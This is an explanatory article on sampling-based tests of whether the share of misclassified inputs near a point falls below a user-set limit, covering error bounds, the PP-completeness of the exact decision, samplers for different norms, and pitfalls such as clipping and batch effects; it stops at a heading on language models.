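# Probabilistic algorithms for deciding neural network robustness with user-set error bounds

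## The question: is the share of misclassified nearby inputs below a limit?

A probabilistic robustness test checks how often a neural network misclassifies an input after small random changes. The user picks an input, a region of similar inputs around it, and a limit on the share of errors, such as 1%. The algorithm draws random inputs from the region, runs the network on each one, counts the errors, and returns either "pass" (the share is below the limit) or "reject". Because the algorithm checks only a sample, its answer can be wrong, and the user sets the maximum probability of a wrong answer.

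Most of the networks in this literature are image classifiers. A classifier is a function F that takes an input x and returns one label from a fixed list. A network for handwritten digits, for example, takes the 784 pixel values of a 28 × 28 image, computes a score for each of the ten digits and returns the digit with the highest score. An adversarial example is an input that differs only slightly from a correctly classified one but receives a wrong label. For instance, the network might label an image of a 1 as a 7 after faint changes to some pixels. The name comes from attackers who construct such inputs on purpose, but here it covers any misclassified input in the region.

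A norm makes "slightly" precise by measuring the size of a change. Suppose a perturbation changes one pixel by 3 and another by 4. Its ℓ1 norm, the sum of the changes, is 7. Its ℓ2 norm, the straight-line distance, is 5. Its ℓ∞ norm, the largest single change, is 4. The norm ball B(x\*, r) of radius r contains all inputs within distance r of the original input x\*, so the altered image is inside the ℓ∞ ball of radius 4 but outside the ℓ2 ball of radius 4. A radius is meaningful only with a stated norm and pixel scale. Some papers use pixel values from 0 to 255 and others from 0 to 1, so a radius of 2 on the first scale is 2/255 on the second.

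### From the worst case to a proportion

Worst-case robustness is the absence of any misclassified input in the region. With l\* for the correct label of x\*, the condition is

$$F(x) = l^* \quad \text{for every } x \in B(x^*, r).$$

In a toy example, a classifier reads one light sensor and returns "lamp on" when the reading is above 100. The lamp is on, and the sensor reads 110. With radius 8, the region runs from 102 to 118, and the classifier is worst-case robust because it labels every reading in the region correctly. With radius 12, the region runs from 98 to 122. Even one mislabeled reading rules out worst-case robustness, and the classifier now mislabels those from 98 to 100.

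The adversarial proportion p records how much of the region is bad. It is the probability that an input drawn at random from the region is misclassified:

$$p = \Pr_{x \sim D}\big(F(x) \neq l^*\big),$$

where D is the distribution of the draws. If D is uniform, p is the misclassified volume divided by the total volume, which for the lamp at radius 12 is 2/24, or 8.3%. The user sets a tolerated proportion ε, and the network is ε-robust in the region when p < ε. Huang, Yang and colleagues (2021), in *ε-weakened Robustness of Deep Neural Networks*, define the same property from the other side, as a correctly classified share above 1 − ε. Baluta, Chua and colleagues (2020), in *Scalable Quantitative Verification For Deep Neural Networks*, use the name "adversarial density" for p.

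With ε = 0.01 and a radius of 10.1, the lamp classifier mislabels 0.1/20.2 of the region, just under 0.5%, so it is ε-robust but not worst-case robust. Worst-case robustness does imply ε-robustness, since a region with no misclassified inputs has p = 0. Oddly, a network can be ε-robust around an input it misclassifies, because a single point has no volume.

### Why anyone would ask about p

Many disturbances come from nobody in particular. Huang and colleagues mention a raindrop on a camera and changes in light and shade; Weng, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *PROVEN*, add data quantization, input preprocessing and background noise. For a network in such a setting, Mangal, Nori and Orso (2019), in *Robustness of Neural Networks*, argue that worst-case robustness is too strong a demand, because an error on a very unlikely input may be acceptable in practice. (An attacker does not draw at random,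 so p is a poor guide to attacks.)

The two criteria can give very different results. Huang and colleagues compared them on a small convolutional network for CIFAR-10, a standard set of 32 × 32 colour photographs in ten classes. For most test images, the largest ℓ∞ radius that the worst-case verifier ERAN could prove safe was below 2 on the 0–255 scale. Their sampling test, with ε = 0.001, passed 70% of the regions at radius 18.49. ERAN understates the safe radius because it uses over-approximations, and the sampling test drew too few inputs for its stated error rates, but a ninefold gap is hard to attribute to either flaw.

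Some engineering requirements are already stated as failure rates. In *Bounding the Black Box*, Levy and Perl (2026) give the example of aviation, where a flight-control function may fail with a probability of at most 10⁻⁹ per hour. They find no such number in the EU AI Act or any other major AI framework, and propose that a public authority set an acceptable failure probability, which a statistical test would then check. A limit on p applies to each draw, not to each hour. A camera recording 30 frames a second produces 108,000 an hour, and if every frame were a random draw from a region with p = 0.01, the network would misclassify about 1,080 of them. An ε of 1% is convenient for explaining the method but is far looser than an aviation standard.

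The last reason is that worst-case verifiers sometimes return no answer. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, report a trial of α,β-CROWN, the tool that won that year, on 60,000 robustness tasks from six image classifiers. With a limit of 1,000 seconds per task, 2,994 tasks timed out, and the timeout rate reached 14.33% for one network. These networks came from certified training, which aims to make such proofs possible. The best tool solved 63.3% of the tasks in a competition set drawn partly from those timeouts, and 80% of the tasks in the set for CIFAR-100, a version of CIFAR with 100 classes.

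In the same competition, α,β-CROWN solved all 18 tasks on VGG16, a network with 138 million parameters, although some of those tasks perturb only a single pixel. This makes it out of date to treat large networks as altogether beyond worst-case verification, as papers from around 2020 tend to do. The better argument against relying on worst-case verification today is that timeouts remain common on hard tasks and that a "no" is often uninformative. Huang and colleagues cite a well-trained ResNet on ImageNet for which more than 90% of regions contain an adversarial example at radius 2/255. For those regions, the worst-case answer does not distinguish a network that fails on one draw in a billion from one that fails on one in five.

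### Finding, estimating and deciding

An attack searches for one adversarial example. If it succeeds, the network is not worst-case robust, and the example's distance from x\* is an upper bound on the distance to the nearest one. Verifiers give a lower bound on this distance by proving that no adversarial example exists within some radius, as Baluta and colleagues explain. We can infer almost nothing about p from a successful attack. For example, an attack on the lamp classifier finds the same reading, 99.95, at radius 10.1, where p is 0.5%, and at radius 100, where p is 45%.

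Estimating p means giving it a numerical value. Computing p exactly is infeasible for large networks, so the usual estimate is the share of misclassified inputs among n random draws. Deciding only requires determining whether p is below ε.

Passing the region whenever the estimate falls below ε can pass a region that should fail. Suppose p is 0.012 and ε is 0.01. Among 1,000 draws the expected number of failures is 12, but there is about a 24% chance of nine or fewer, which would put the estimate below the limit. A small sample may contain no failures at all. *ProCerDCL* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of 100 draws at p = 0.01, which contain no failure with probability 0.99¹⁰⁰, about 37%. Huang and colleagues object to bare estimates in general because the true value may lie on either side of the threshold, and the user does not know the probability of a wrong decision.

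An estimate with guaranteed accuracy answers the question but requires many draws. For a limit of 0.1, a precision of 0.001 and a 1% chance of error, Baluta and colleagues calculate that a direct application of their bound requires more than 55 million draws. Hoeffding's inequality, another textbook bound, reduces this to about 10.6 million. Many of these draws are unnecessary when p is far from the limit. If five of the first ten draws fail, we don't need to know whether p is 0.4 or 0.6, because a region with p at or below 0.005 would produce five or more failures in ten draws less than once in a billion runs.

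### A coin with an unknown bias

Each draw has two possible outcomes, failure or no failure, and the chance of a failure is p every time. Drawing inputs is therefore the same experiment as tossing a coin that lands heads with an unknown probability p. If the draws are independent, the number of failures K among n draws follows the binomial distribution:

$$\Pr(K = k) = \binom{n}{k} p^k (1-p)^{n-k}.$$

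Nothing about the network's architecture enters this formula. A test needs only the ability to run the network and compare labels.

Two errors are possible. A false pass lets through a region whose p is at or above ε. A false rejection turns down a region that is comfortably good, meaning that its p is at or below a lower limit ε₀, which the user sets somewhere below ε. The false pass rate β and the false rejection rate α are the largest chances of these errors that the user will accept:

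$$\Pr(\text{pass}) \le \beta \ \text{ if } p \ge \varepsilon, \qquad \Pr(\text{reject}) \le \alpha \ \text{ if } p \le \varepsilon_0.$$

With ε = 0.01, ε₀ = 0.005 and α = β = 0.001, a region with at least 1% of its inputs misclassified passes at most once in a thousand runs on average, and a region with at most 0.5% misclassified fails at most that often. Huang and colleagues consider a false pass the more dangerous error. Their paper takes "the region is ε-robust" as the hypothesis under test, so its "false positive" means rejecting a good region and its "false negative" means passing a bad one.

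The indifference zone is the range of p between ε₀ and ε, where neither guarantee applies and a two-answer test may return either answer. The lamp classifier at radius 10.2 has p = 0.2/20.4, or 0.98%, so it is ε-robust, but a test may still reject it without breaking either guarantee. Some gap between ε₀ and ε is unavoidable. With 10,000 draws, a region with p = 0.0099 produces 99 failures on average and one with p = 0.0101 produces 101, while chance alone moves the count by about 10 either way. For any fixed number of draws, the probability of a pass is a polynomial in p, so it changes smoothly and cannot drop from 0.999 to 0.001 at a single point. The user can narrow the zone by taking more draws.

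Authors place the zone differently, which changes what a pass means. Baluta and colleagues put it above their threshold θ, from θ to θ + η, so a "yes" from their algorithm is strong evidence only against values of p above θ + η. To reproduce the numbers above, a user would have to set θ = 0.005 and η = 0.005. Li and colleagues allow a third answer, "none", for insufficient evidence. When p is inside the zone, they count either definite answer as an error and bound the chance of each.

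The only random part of these guarantees is which inputs the sampler draws. An ordinary network gives the same image the same label on every run, so once the network, the region and the distribution are fixed, p is a fixed number, and the region either is ε-robust or is not. β therefore bounds the probability that a bad region passes, which is different from the probability that a region which passed is bad. If a user tests 10,000 regions and every one of them has p ≥ 0.01, up to ten will pass on average at β = 0.001, and all of those passes will be wrong.

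*Get Global Guarantees* (2025) criticises guarantees of this form for stacking one probability on another, and lists the underlying property as unverifiable from samples. No finite sample can prove p < ε with certainty, but the stacking is harmless as long as p, which describes the region, is not confused with β, which describes the procedure and is under the user's control.

### A short history

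Researchers formulated the question in 2018 and 2019. In December 2018 Weng and colleagues released PROVEN, which uses linear bounds computed from the network's weights to bound the probability that random noise changes a label. In February 2019 Mangal and colleagues proposed "probabilistic robustness" for non-adversarial settings, defined over pairs of nearby inputs. Later that year Teodora Baluta and colleagues released NPAQ, which estimates the number of bad inputs with a formal guarantee, but only for binarized networks. According to Huang and colleagues, it took 20 hours per input once a network had more than 50,000 parameters. Baluta and colleagues' 2020 method, PROVERO, uses sampling instead of counting, treats the network as a black box, and answers the yes/no question directly. Huang and colleagues finished their work on ε-weakened robustness in November 2020 and posted it in October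 2021. The conference version, *ε-weakened Robustness of Deep Neural Networks* (2022), appeared that July at ISSTA, a software-testing conference. Researchers have also continued to develop methods that use the network's weights, such as *BaB-prob* (2025), which handles Gaussian noise. The newest sampling methods are sequential, meaning they check the evidence as samples arrive and may stop early. Li and colleagues published one, ProCerDCL, in October 2026, mainly to check whether a compiled network still returns the same labels as the original.

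## Why the exact decision is hard and an approximate one is cheap

The exact decision has no indifference zone, so the answer must be yes whenever p < ε and no otherwise, even if a single input makes the difference. Huang and colleagues prove that this decision is PP-complete, meaning that it is among the hardest problems in the class PP, and nobody knows an efficient algorithm for it. Sampling solves an easier problem, because it allows an indifference zone and a small probability of error. With ε = 0.01, ε₀ = 0.005 and both error rates at 0.001, it needs only about 11,000 runs of the network, however large the network is.

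### Finding, comparing and counting

If pixel values are whole numbers, a region contains finitely many images. In an ℓ∞ ball of radius 2 on the 0–255 scale, each of the 784 pixels of a handwritten digit can take five values (fewer near 0 or 255), so the region contains up to M = 5⁷⁸⁴ inputs, about 10⁵⁴⁸, which is too many to check one by one. Complexity theorists call an algorithm efficient if its running time is polynomial, meaning at most a fixed power of the problem's size (here, the number of pixels and the size of the network).

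Deciding whether the region contains any misclassified input is a problem in NP, the class of yes/no problems whose "yes" answers are easy to check given the right evidence. Here the evidence is one misclassified image. Counting the misclassified inputs is a problem in #P ("sharp P"), the class of counting versions of NP problems. Deciding whether p is below ε is between these two in difficulty. It is at least as hard as the NP problem because, when ε = 1/M, p is below ε only if the region contains no misclassified inputs.

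Deciding exactly whether p is below a limit is also nearly as hard as counting. Suppose three of eight inputs are bad and we can ask only whether p is below a limit we choose. We learn that p is below 4/8 but not below 2/8 or 3/8, so the count must be 3. The same binary search finds the exact count among 5⁷⁸⁴ inputs after about 1,821 questions, if the limit ε can have as many digits as the search needs. Akmal and Williams (2021), in *MAJORITY-3SAT (and Related Problems) in Polynomial Time*, trace this equivalence to work by Gill and Simon in the 1970s. For exact answers, moving from counting to comparing therefore saves very little, although Huang and colleagues present it as a reduction in complexity.

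### A majority vote with no minimum margin

PP stands for "probabilistic polynomial time". A yes/no problem is in PP if some efficient randomized algorithm gives the wrong answer with probability below 1/2 on every input. In principle, anyone could find the right answer by running the algorithm many times and taking a majority vote.

The definition of PP sets no minimum margin above one half. If each run is right 51% of the time, a majority vote over about 24,000 runs is wrong one time in a thousand. If each run is right with probability 1/2 + 10⁻⁵⁴⁸, the same reliability takes on the order of 10¹⁰⁹⁶ runs. A smaller class, BPP, requires a fixed margin, such as being right at least two thirds of the time, so fewer than a hundred runs are enough. Random sampling is therefore a practical way to solve problems in BPP, but it may not be for problems in PP.

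### The decision is in PP

To show that the ε-robustness decision is in PP, Huang and colleagues give a suitable algorithm. It starts by tossing a fair coin. On heads, it draws one input from the region and answers yes if the network labels it correctly. On tails, it ignores the network and answers yes with probability ε − δ, where δ is a tiny offset. Altogether,

$$\Pr(\text{yes}) = \tfrac12(1-p) + \tfrac12(\varepsilon-\delta) = \tfrac12 + \tfrac12(\varepsilon - p - \delta).$$

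This is above 1/2 exactly when p < ε − δ. The offset δ breaks the tie at p = ε, where the right answer is no but the algorithm without δ would answer yes exactly half the time.

The proof requires δ to be smaller than the gap between ε and the nearest value below it that p can take. Huang and colleagues set δ = 1/|D|ⁿ⁺¹, where n is the number of input coordinates and |D| is the number of values each can take. They assume the gap is at least 1/|D|ⁿ. This is true when εM is a whole number, as with ε = 1/2 and an even number of inputs, but not in general. For example, seven on/off pixels give 128 inputs. If a network mislabels one of them, then p = 1/128, or 0.78%, and the region is ε-robust at ε = 0.01. Here δ is 1/2⁸, or 0.39%, which is larger than the gap of 0.22%. The algorithm answers yes with probability 0.4991, so the majority vote gives the wrong answer.

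A smaller offset repairs the proof. If ε has s binary digits after the point, then p and ε are both multiples of 1/(M·2ˢ), so they differ by at least that much unless they are equal. Half that gap is a safe offset, and it has few enough digits for an efficient algorithm to handle. Some equivalent definitions of PP need no offset, because they let the algorithm answer yes exactly half the time when the right answer is no. The theorem holds for finite input sets. For real-valued inputs there is no smallest gap between p and ε, and the proof does not cover them, although the main text of the paper states the theorem without this restriction.

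### Building a network from a logical formula

The other half of the proof shows that the decision is at least as hard as every problem in PP. To show this, it is enough to translate one known PP-complete problem into a question about networks. Huang and colleagues use majority satisfiability, the problem of deciding whether more than half of the 2ⁿ possible settings of n variables make a formula true. Each variable is either 1 (true) or 0 (false). The formula is made of clauses that join variables or their negations with "or", and it is true when all its clauses are true.

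A small formula shows the translation at work. It is adapted from an example by Dias and Lima (2026), in *Limits and Constants of OpenAI's Claimed ETH Refutation*, with the first variable negated:

$$(\lnot x_1 \lor x_2) \land (x_2 \lor x_3).$$

The "not" gadget computes 1 − x₁, which turns 0 into 1 and 1 into 0. The "clause" gadget adds up the clause's entries and passes the result through a ReLU, the standard network unit that computes max(0, z):

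$$y = 1 - \max\big(0,\ 1 - (\text{sum of the entries})\big).$$

If at least one entry is 1, the ReLU outputs 0 and y = 1. Otherwise it outputs 1 and y = 0. The network then adds the y values and compares the total with m − 0.5, where m is the number of clauses. Here the threshold is 1.5, so only a total of 2 produces the label "true".

| x₁ x₂ x₃ | First clause | Second clause | Total | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
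| 0 0 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | false |
| 0 0 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | true |
| 0 1 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | true |
| 0 1 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | true |
| 1 0 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | false |
| 1 0 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | false |
| 1 1 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | true |
| 1 1 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | true |

We complete the translation by setting the correct label to "true", the central input to (0, 0, 0), and the ℓ∞ radius to 1. Each coordinate can only be 0 or 1, so the region contains all eight settings. The network mislabels three of them, so p = 3/8 and the region is ε-robust at ε = 1/2. One of the three is the central input, which the definition allows.

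In general, p < 1/2 exactly when more than half of the settings make the formula true. Exactly half is not enough. The formula (x₁ ∨ x₂) ∧ (¬x₂ ∨ x₃) is true for four of the eight settings, so p = 1/2 and the region is not ε-robust. The last line of Huang and colleagues' proof has "at least" where it needs "more than", but this is only a slip, because an earlier step converts one version of the problem into the other.

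That step adds one variable and a formula ψ that is true for just over half of all settings:

$$\psi = x_1 \lor (x_2 \land x_3 \land \dots \land x_n).$$

The formula ψ is true for all 2ⁿ⁻¹ settings with x₁ = 1 and for one setting with x₁ = 0, where all the other variables are 1. The combined formula is the original formula when the new variable is 0 and ψ when it is 1. If the original is true for k settings, the combined formula is true for k + 2ⁿ⁻¹ + 1 of its 2ⁿ⁺¹ settings. This is more than half exactly when k is at least 2ⁿ⁻¹.

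The construction is quick to carry out because it needs only one ReLU per clause. An efficient exact test for ε-robustness would therefore give an efficient way to solve majority satisfiability and every other problem in PP. The problem is also hard for stricter limits than 1/2. If we add five more on/off inputs and put the negations of all five in every clause, the formula can be false only when all five are 1, which divides p by 32. The new p is then below 1/64, about 1.6%, exactly when the old p was below 1/2.

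### The hardness needs long clauses

Majority satisfiability is easy to decide for some kinds of formula. Akmal and Williams proved that, for any fixed k, if no clause has more than k entries, an algorithm can decide in linear time whether at least half of the settings make the formula true. The same holds for other fixed fractions. The result was surprising because several earlier papers had asserted that the three-entry version was intractable.

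A clause with three different variables is false for one setting in eight. If a formula contains six such clauses with no variable in common, at most (7/8)⁶ of the settings, or 45%, make all six true, which is less than half, so the answer is no. If it has no six such clauses, every clause contains at least one variable from a set of at most 15, and the algorithm can use that set. The full proof is much more involved, because counting the settings that satisfy a formula is hard even when its clauses have only two entries.

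Huang and colleagues' reduction uses the "more than half" version, whose difficulty depends on clause length. Akmal and Williams show that it is easy for clauses of up to three entries and NP-complete (among the hardest problems in NP) from four entries on. The proof of PP-hardness needs clauses of unlimited length. A single long clause may be enough, since adding one to a formula with four-entry clauses makes even the "at least half" version PP-complete again.

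This gives little hope of an easy exact test for ordinary networks. A long clause corresponds to a unit with many incoming connections, and in a fully connected digit classifier every first-layer unit is connected to all 784 pixels. Limiting the connections would not help, because a network can compute a long "or" in stages, over several layers. The hidden units used for this are not inputs, so they leave p unchanged, whereas splitting a long clause in a formula the usual way adds new variables and so changes the number of settings.

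### The hardness is conditional

Nobody has proved that PP-complete problems lack efficient algorithms. A proof that P ≠ NP, meaning that some problems in NP have no polynomial-time algorithm, would also prove this, because PP contains NP. Lance Fortnow believes P ≠ NP but does not expect to see a proof in his lifetime (*Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown*, Computational Complexity blog, 3 December 2026).

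Aaronson (2026) reports in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* that Anthropic and OpenAI each proved in November that the permanent, a matrix function closely tied to the counting class #P, has no polynomial-size circuit of additions and multiplications. This fits the belief that exact counting is hard, but it does not rule out other kinds of algorithm.

Another result weakens the theoretical case that exact robustness tests are hard, but it doesn't speed them up in practice. In October OpenAI refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a conjecture implying that counting the settings that make a formula with short clauses true takes time exponential in the number of variables. The new algorithm is faster than that but still far from polynomial, and Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) notes that it gives nothing new for NP problems in general. Dias and Lima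 worked out the constants hidden in the proof. For formulas with a bounded number of clauses per variable, they found no guaranteed speed-up over trying every setting unless the formula is too large to write down.

### What sampling solves instead

Sampling avoids the hard cases by giving no guarantee when p lies inside the indifference zone. Complexity theorists call this a promise problem, meaning that the algorithm has to be reliable only on inputs that meet a stated condition, and nobody checks whether they meet it. Here the condition is that p lies outside the zone.

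Unlike PP, the approximate problem has a margin, which is the width of the zone between ε₀ and ε. After N draws, the observed share of failures typically differs from p by about √(p(1−p)/N). To tell ε₀ from ε, this error must be well below ε − ε₀, so the number of draws needed grows with 1/(ε − ε₀)². In the running example, raising ε₀ from 0.005 to 0.0095 makes the zone ten times narrower and increases the number of draws from about 11,000 to about 1.5 million.

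A larger image makes each draw slower but does not require more draws, because the number of pixels does not appear in this calculation. Huang and colleagues' timings at ε = 0.01 are consistent with this. With the same maximum number of draws, a decision took 0.02 seconds on a small digit network and 4.86 seconds on VGG19, a much larger network for photographs.

This holds for additive error, where an estimate may miss p by a fixed amount such as 0.005. Multiplicative error, where the estimate must be within a fixed factor of p, is much harder to control. Suppose a region has 2¹⁰⁰ inputs and either none or one of them is bad. An estimate of zero is accurate to within 0.005 in both cases, but an estimate within a factor of two must be zero in the first case and positive in the second, so computing it requires finding out whether a bad input exists. *Quantitative Verification of Neural Networks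 And Its Security Applications* (Baluta, Shen and colleagues, 2019) shows that no efficient sampling method can guarantee multiplicative accuracy for every network unless NP = RP, which would give every NP problem an efficient randomized algorithm. Huang and colleagues' remark that Monte Carlo approximation can take time exponential in the dimension can also be true only of multiplicative error.

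The decision becomes hard again when the indifference zone shrinks to almost nothing. Huang and colleagues first derive their test with ε₀ as the closest machine number below ε. In standard 64-bit arithmetic, the closest number below 0.01 is about 1.7 × 10⁻¹⁸ away, and telling the two apart at error rates of 0.001 takes about 1.3 × 10³⁵ draws. At a billion draws per second, that is about four billion billion years. Their actual algorithm uses a wider gap, with ε₀ = 0.005 when ε = 0.01. They describe it as polynomial in the input dimension and the size of the network, which is correct for a fixed gap, but each tenfold reduction in the gap multiplies the number of draws by about 100.

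When the formula ψ has 100 variables, the network built from it has p = 1/2 − 2⁻¹⁰⁰, so it is ε-robust at ε = 1/2 by a margin of one input. This is clear from the formula, but a sampler would need about 10⁶¹ draws to distinguish p from 1/2. With ε₀ = 0.49, a test takes about 95,000 draws and may return either answer.

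## Choosing the region, the sampler and the test for failure

The lamp classifier at radius 12 mislabels readings between 98 and 100. If all readings from 98 to 122 are equally likely, p is 8.3%. If the disturbance is instead the sum of two independent errors, each uniform between −6 and 6, the readings cover the same range but large shifts are rarer, so p is 1.4%. With a limit of 5%, the classifier should fail under the first distribution and pass under the second. Because a verdict applies to one distribution of inputs, anyone who reports it has to state the radius, its norm and pixel scale, how impossible pixel values are handled, and how likely each input is.

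Huang and colleagues use the uniform distribution. This means that every image in the region is equally likely if pixels are whole numbers, and that parts of the region with equal volume are equally likely if pixels are real numbers. The two cases need different samplers. At radius 2, a whole-number pixel has five possible changes, which should each have probability 20%. If a sampler instead draws a real number between −2 and 2 and rounds it, −2 and 2 each come up only 12.5% of the time.

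Impossible pixel values matter more. With an ℓ∞ radius of 20, an unclipped sampler moves a black pixel, whose value is 0, to anything between −20 and 20, an average change of 10. Clipping sets the negative values to 0, which halves the average change to 5. Drawing only from the valid part of the region, 0 to 20, brings it back to 10. Li and colleagues define their region as the valid part of the ball, but their experiments follow PROVERO's protocol and leave the values unclipped. Huang and colleagues' published samplers have no clipping step either. When Li and colleagues clipped the draws for LeNet-5, a small digit network, the passing radii became 1.55 times larger, because most of a digit image is black background and clipping cancels half of the noise there.

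### Drawing from a ball

The ℓ∞ ball is easy to sample because it is a box. The sampler draws each coordinate's change independently and uniformly between −r and r and adds it to x\*. The amount of computation is proportional to the number of coordinates n. Restricting the draws to valid pixel values is also easy, since it only shortens some of the intervals.

For the other norms, Huang and colleagues use samplers that construct a point inside the ball directly. Rejection sampling, which draws points from the box enclosing the ball and discards those outside the ball, fails in high dimensions. For the ℓ2 norm, it keeps 79% of points in two dimensions and 0.25% in ten. For a digit image with 784 pixels, it keeps about one in 10⁸⁸⁹, so in practice it never returns a sample. It keeps even fewer points for the ℓ1 norm, whose ball fills only 1/n! of its box in n dimensions.

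For the ℓ2 ball:

1. Draw n independent values from the standard normal distribution. Their joint density depends only on the length of the resulting vector, so all directions are equally likely.
2. Divide the vector by its length, which leaves a random direction.
3. Draw U uniformly between 0 and 1, multiply the direction by r·U^(1/n), and add the result to x\*.

The exponent 1/n is needed because a ball of radius t contains a share (t/r)ⁿ of the region's volume. Without it, the distance would be uniformly distributed and half of the samples would land within r/2 of the centre, although that inner ball contains only 2⁻⁷⁸⁴ of the volume of a digit image's region. The noise would be far too weak, and the test would pass regions that should fail. Huang and colleagues compute U from the length of the normal vector instead of drawing it separately, which gives the same distribution. The running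 time is again proportional to n.

For the ℓ1 ball:

1. Draw n values uniformly between 0 and r and sort them.
2. Take the gaps between neighbouring values, starting from 0.
3. Give each gap a random sign and add the gaps to x\*.

With r = 10 and draws of 7, 2 and 6, the sorted values are 2, 6 and 7, and the gaps are 2, 4 and 1. The gaps always add up to the largest draw, here 7, which is at most r, so the point is always inside the ball. Sorting makes this the slowest of the three samplers, with an average running time of order n log n, and the ℓ1 tests took longest in Huang and colleagues' timings.

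Radii in different norms can differ by orders of magnitude even when the noise is similar. For one ImageNet photograph, Huang and colleagues found passing radii of the order of 10 in ℓ∞, thousands in ℓ2 and hundreds of thousands in ℓ1. A uniform draw from the ℓ∞ ball of radius 10 around the photograph changes each of its 150,528 coordinates by 5 on average, and the whole change has an ℓ2 length of about 2,200 and an ℓ1 length of about 750,000.

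### What counts as a failure

The failure test takes the network's output and returns yes or no. Huang and colleagues express it with a set Ω of acceptable labels, so that a draw x fails if F(x) is not in Ω. So far Ω has contained only the correct label, but it can contain others. For example, a self-driving car that mistakes a car for a truck will still avoid it, but one that mistakes it for a plane may not, so a user might accept both "car" and "truck" for an image of a car.

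Huang and colleagues tested this on one photograph of a car with ResNet18, a common image network, using the ℓ∞ norm on the 0–255 scale. At ε = 0.001, the largest passing radius was 26.22 when "car" was the only acceptable label. Accepting "truck" as well raised it by 61%, to 42.21. At ε = 0.1, it rose from 35.15 to 59.94. An extra label can never increase p, but how much it helps depends on the image. The set of acceptable labels also depends on the true label. Huang and colleagues consider it safe to read an 80 km/h sign as 60, but the reverse mistake would make the car exceed the speed limit.

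This extension can also apply to worst-case robustness, although they call it inapplicable. A verifier can check that every label in the region belongs to Ω. But the worst-case radius doesn't grow if the nearest adversarial example is classified as a plane and that label is outside Ω.

Some failure tests compare the output with the network's own label for x\* instead of the correct one. These tests measure stability, so a consistently wrong network passes. Li and colleagues' main test counts a failure when a network and its compiled version disagree on an input. A narrower test counts a failure only when the original network keeps its label for x\* and the compiled version does not. With a limit of 10⁻⁴ on a ResNet-18, 1 of 50 regions passed the main test and 12 passed the narrower one, using the same networks and regions.

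### Independent draws and a fixed response

The binomial formula is valid only if the draws are independent and come from the same distribution. A common mistake is to split the work among processors that all start from the same random seed. Ten processors with 100 draws each then produce 100 different inputs, not 1,000, so at p = 0.01 the chance of seeing no failure is 37% instead of 0.004%. Rerunning a test with its old seed also adds no evidence, because it repeats the same draws. Consecutive video frames are not independent either, because a raindrop on the lens stays there from one frame to the next.

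Li and colleagues also require a fixed response, meaning the label for an input must not depend on earlier runs or on the other inputs processed with it. Graphics processors handle inputs in batches, and some network layers, if left in training mode, rescale each input using its batch's average. One unusual draw can then change the labels of other inputs in the batch, so the failures are no longer independent. Randomness inside the network is harmless if it is drawn independently on every run, because the failure count is still binomial, but p then averages over the network's randomness as well as over the inputs.

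Rounding can also change a network's decisions. Computer arithmetic gives slightly different results when it adds the same numbers in a different order, and the order can depend on the batch size. Li and colleagues tested this on about 100,000 perturbed inputs across four combinations of network and compiler, normally run in batches of 256. Repeating a batch ten times, shuffling it, or replacing half of it with other inputs never changed a decision. Running each input alone changed 4 of 25,088 decisions on LeNet-5 and 1 of 25,600 on a ResNet-34, both compiled with TensorRT, which chooses different code for different batch sizes. No decision changed with the other compiler, TorchInductor.

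This hardly matters in the running example, where the indifference zone is 0.005 wide. Four changes in 25,088 is a rate of 0.00016, so p at batch size 1 and p at batch size 256 differ by about that much at most. With ε = 10⁻⁴, the same difference is larger than the limit. A network with p = 0.00005 in batches could have p = 0.0002 on single inputs, so it should pass in the first setting and be rejected in the second. The TorchInductor result doesn't rule this out, because zero changes in about 25,000 runs are compatible with a true rate of 10⁻⁴. Testing at the batch size the system will use avoids the problem, though it makes testing slower for a camera that processes one frame at a time.

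### Rotations, blur and reworded sentences

Norm balls are a poor description of the rotation and blur in images from a camera on a bumpy road, because rotating an image by a few degrees can change many pixels by large amounts. *PRoA* (Zhang, Ruan and Fieldsend, 2022) defines the region by a transformation and a range for its parameters. For example, the sampler draws an angle and rotates the image by it. The rest of the test stays the same, except that a stopping rule lets the number of draws depend on the results.

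The table gives their results for an ordinary ResNet18 on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, with a limit of 5% and 99.99% confidence. The third column shows the number of images for which a search over a grid of parameter values found no failure.

| Change | Range | No failure on the grid | Passed at 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rotation | ±35° | 26.9% | 32.0% |
| Translation | ±30% | 62.8% | 79.4% |
| Scaling | 70% to 130% | 45.4% | 67.1% |
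| Hue | ±90° | 76.9% | 79.6% |
| Saturation | ±30% | 92.3% | 96.4% |
| Brightness and contrast | ±30% each | 72.6% | 84.1% |
| Gaussian blur | squared kernel radius 0 to 9 | 1.0% | 3.4% |

Tolerating some failures helps much less here than it did for pixel noise, especially for rotation, probably because rotation has a single parameter and failures occur over whole intervals of angles. If all angles are equally likely, a 5% failure tolerance covers only 3.5°, and a network that fails at 30° probably also fails at 33°. With so few parameters, a fine grid is a serious alternative to random sampling.

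The certified shares are probably too low, because Zhang and colleagues use a stricter test for failure than a change of label. They count a draw as a failure if any class score moves by at least half the gap between the two highest original scores. Suppose the original scores are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, so half the gap is 0.15. A draw with scores 0.8, 0.15 and 0.05 counts as a failure, even though the network has become more confident in the same label.

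For text, a region can consist of all the sentences made by replacing words with similar ones. *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions* (2019) takes the eight nearest neighbours of each word in a space of word vectors built to keep antonyms far apart, since otherwise "good" might become "bad". With 20 replaceable words and nine options for each, including the original, the region contains about 10¹⁹ sentences. Choosing each word independently and uniformly samples the region uniformly but replaces almost 18 of the 20 words on average. Li and colleagues instead replace each word with a set probability, which serves as the radius. They claim that this distribution is well defined but not that the new sentence keeps its meaning, so some "failures" may be correct labels for a changed text.

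*Quantifying Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions* (Yang, Huang and colleagues, 2022) estimated the share of reworded film reviews that BERT, a language network, classifies correctly. An attack succeeded on more than 89.7% of the reviews by changing 4.5 words on average. Yet in over 90.66% of the regions, BERT gave the right label to more than 90% of random rewordings. Attacks and random noise show the same contrast for images, but the limit on failures here is 10%, much looser than 1%.

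### Language models

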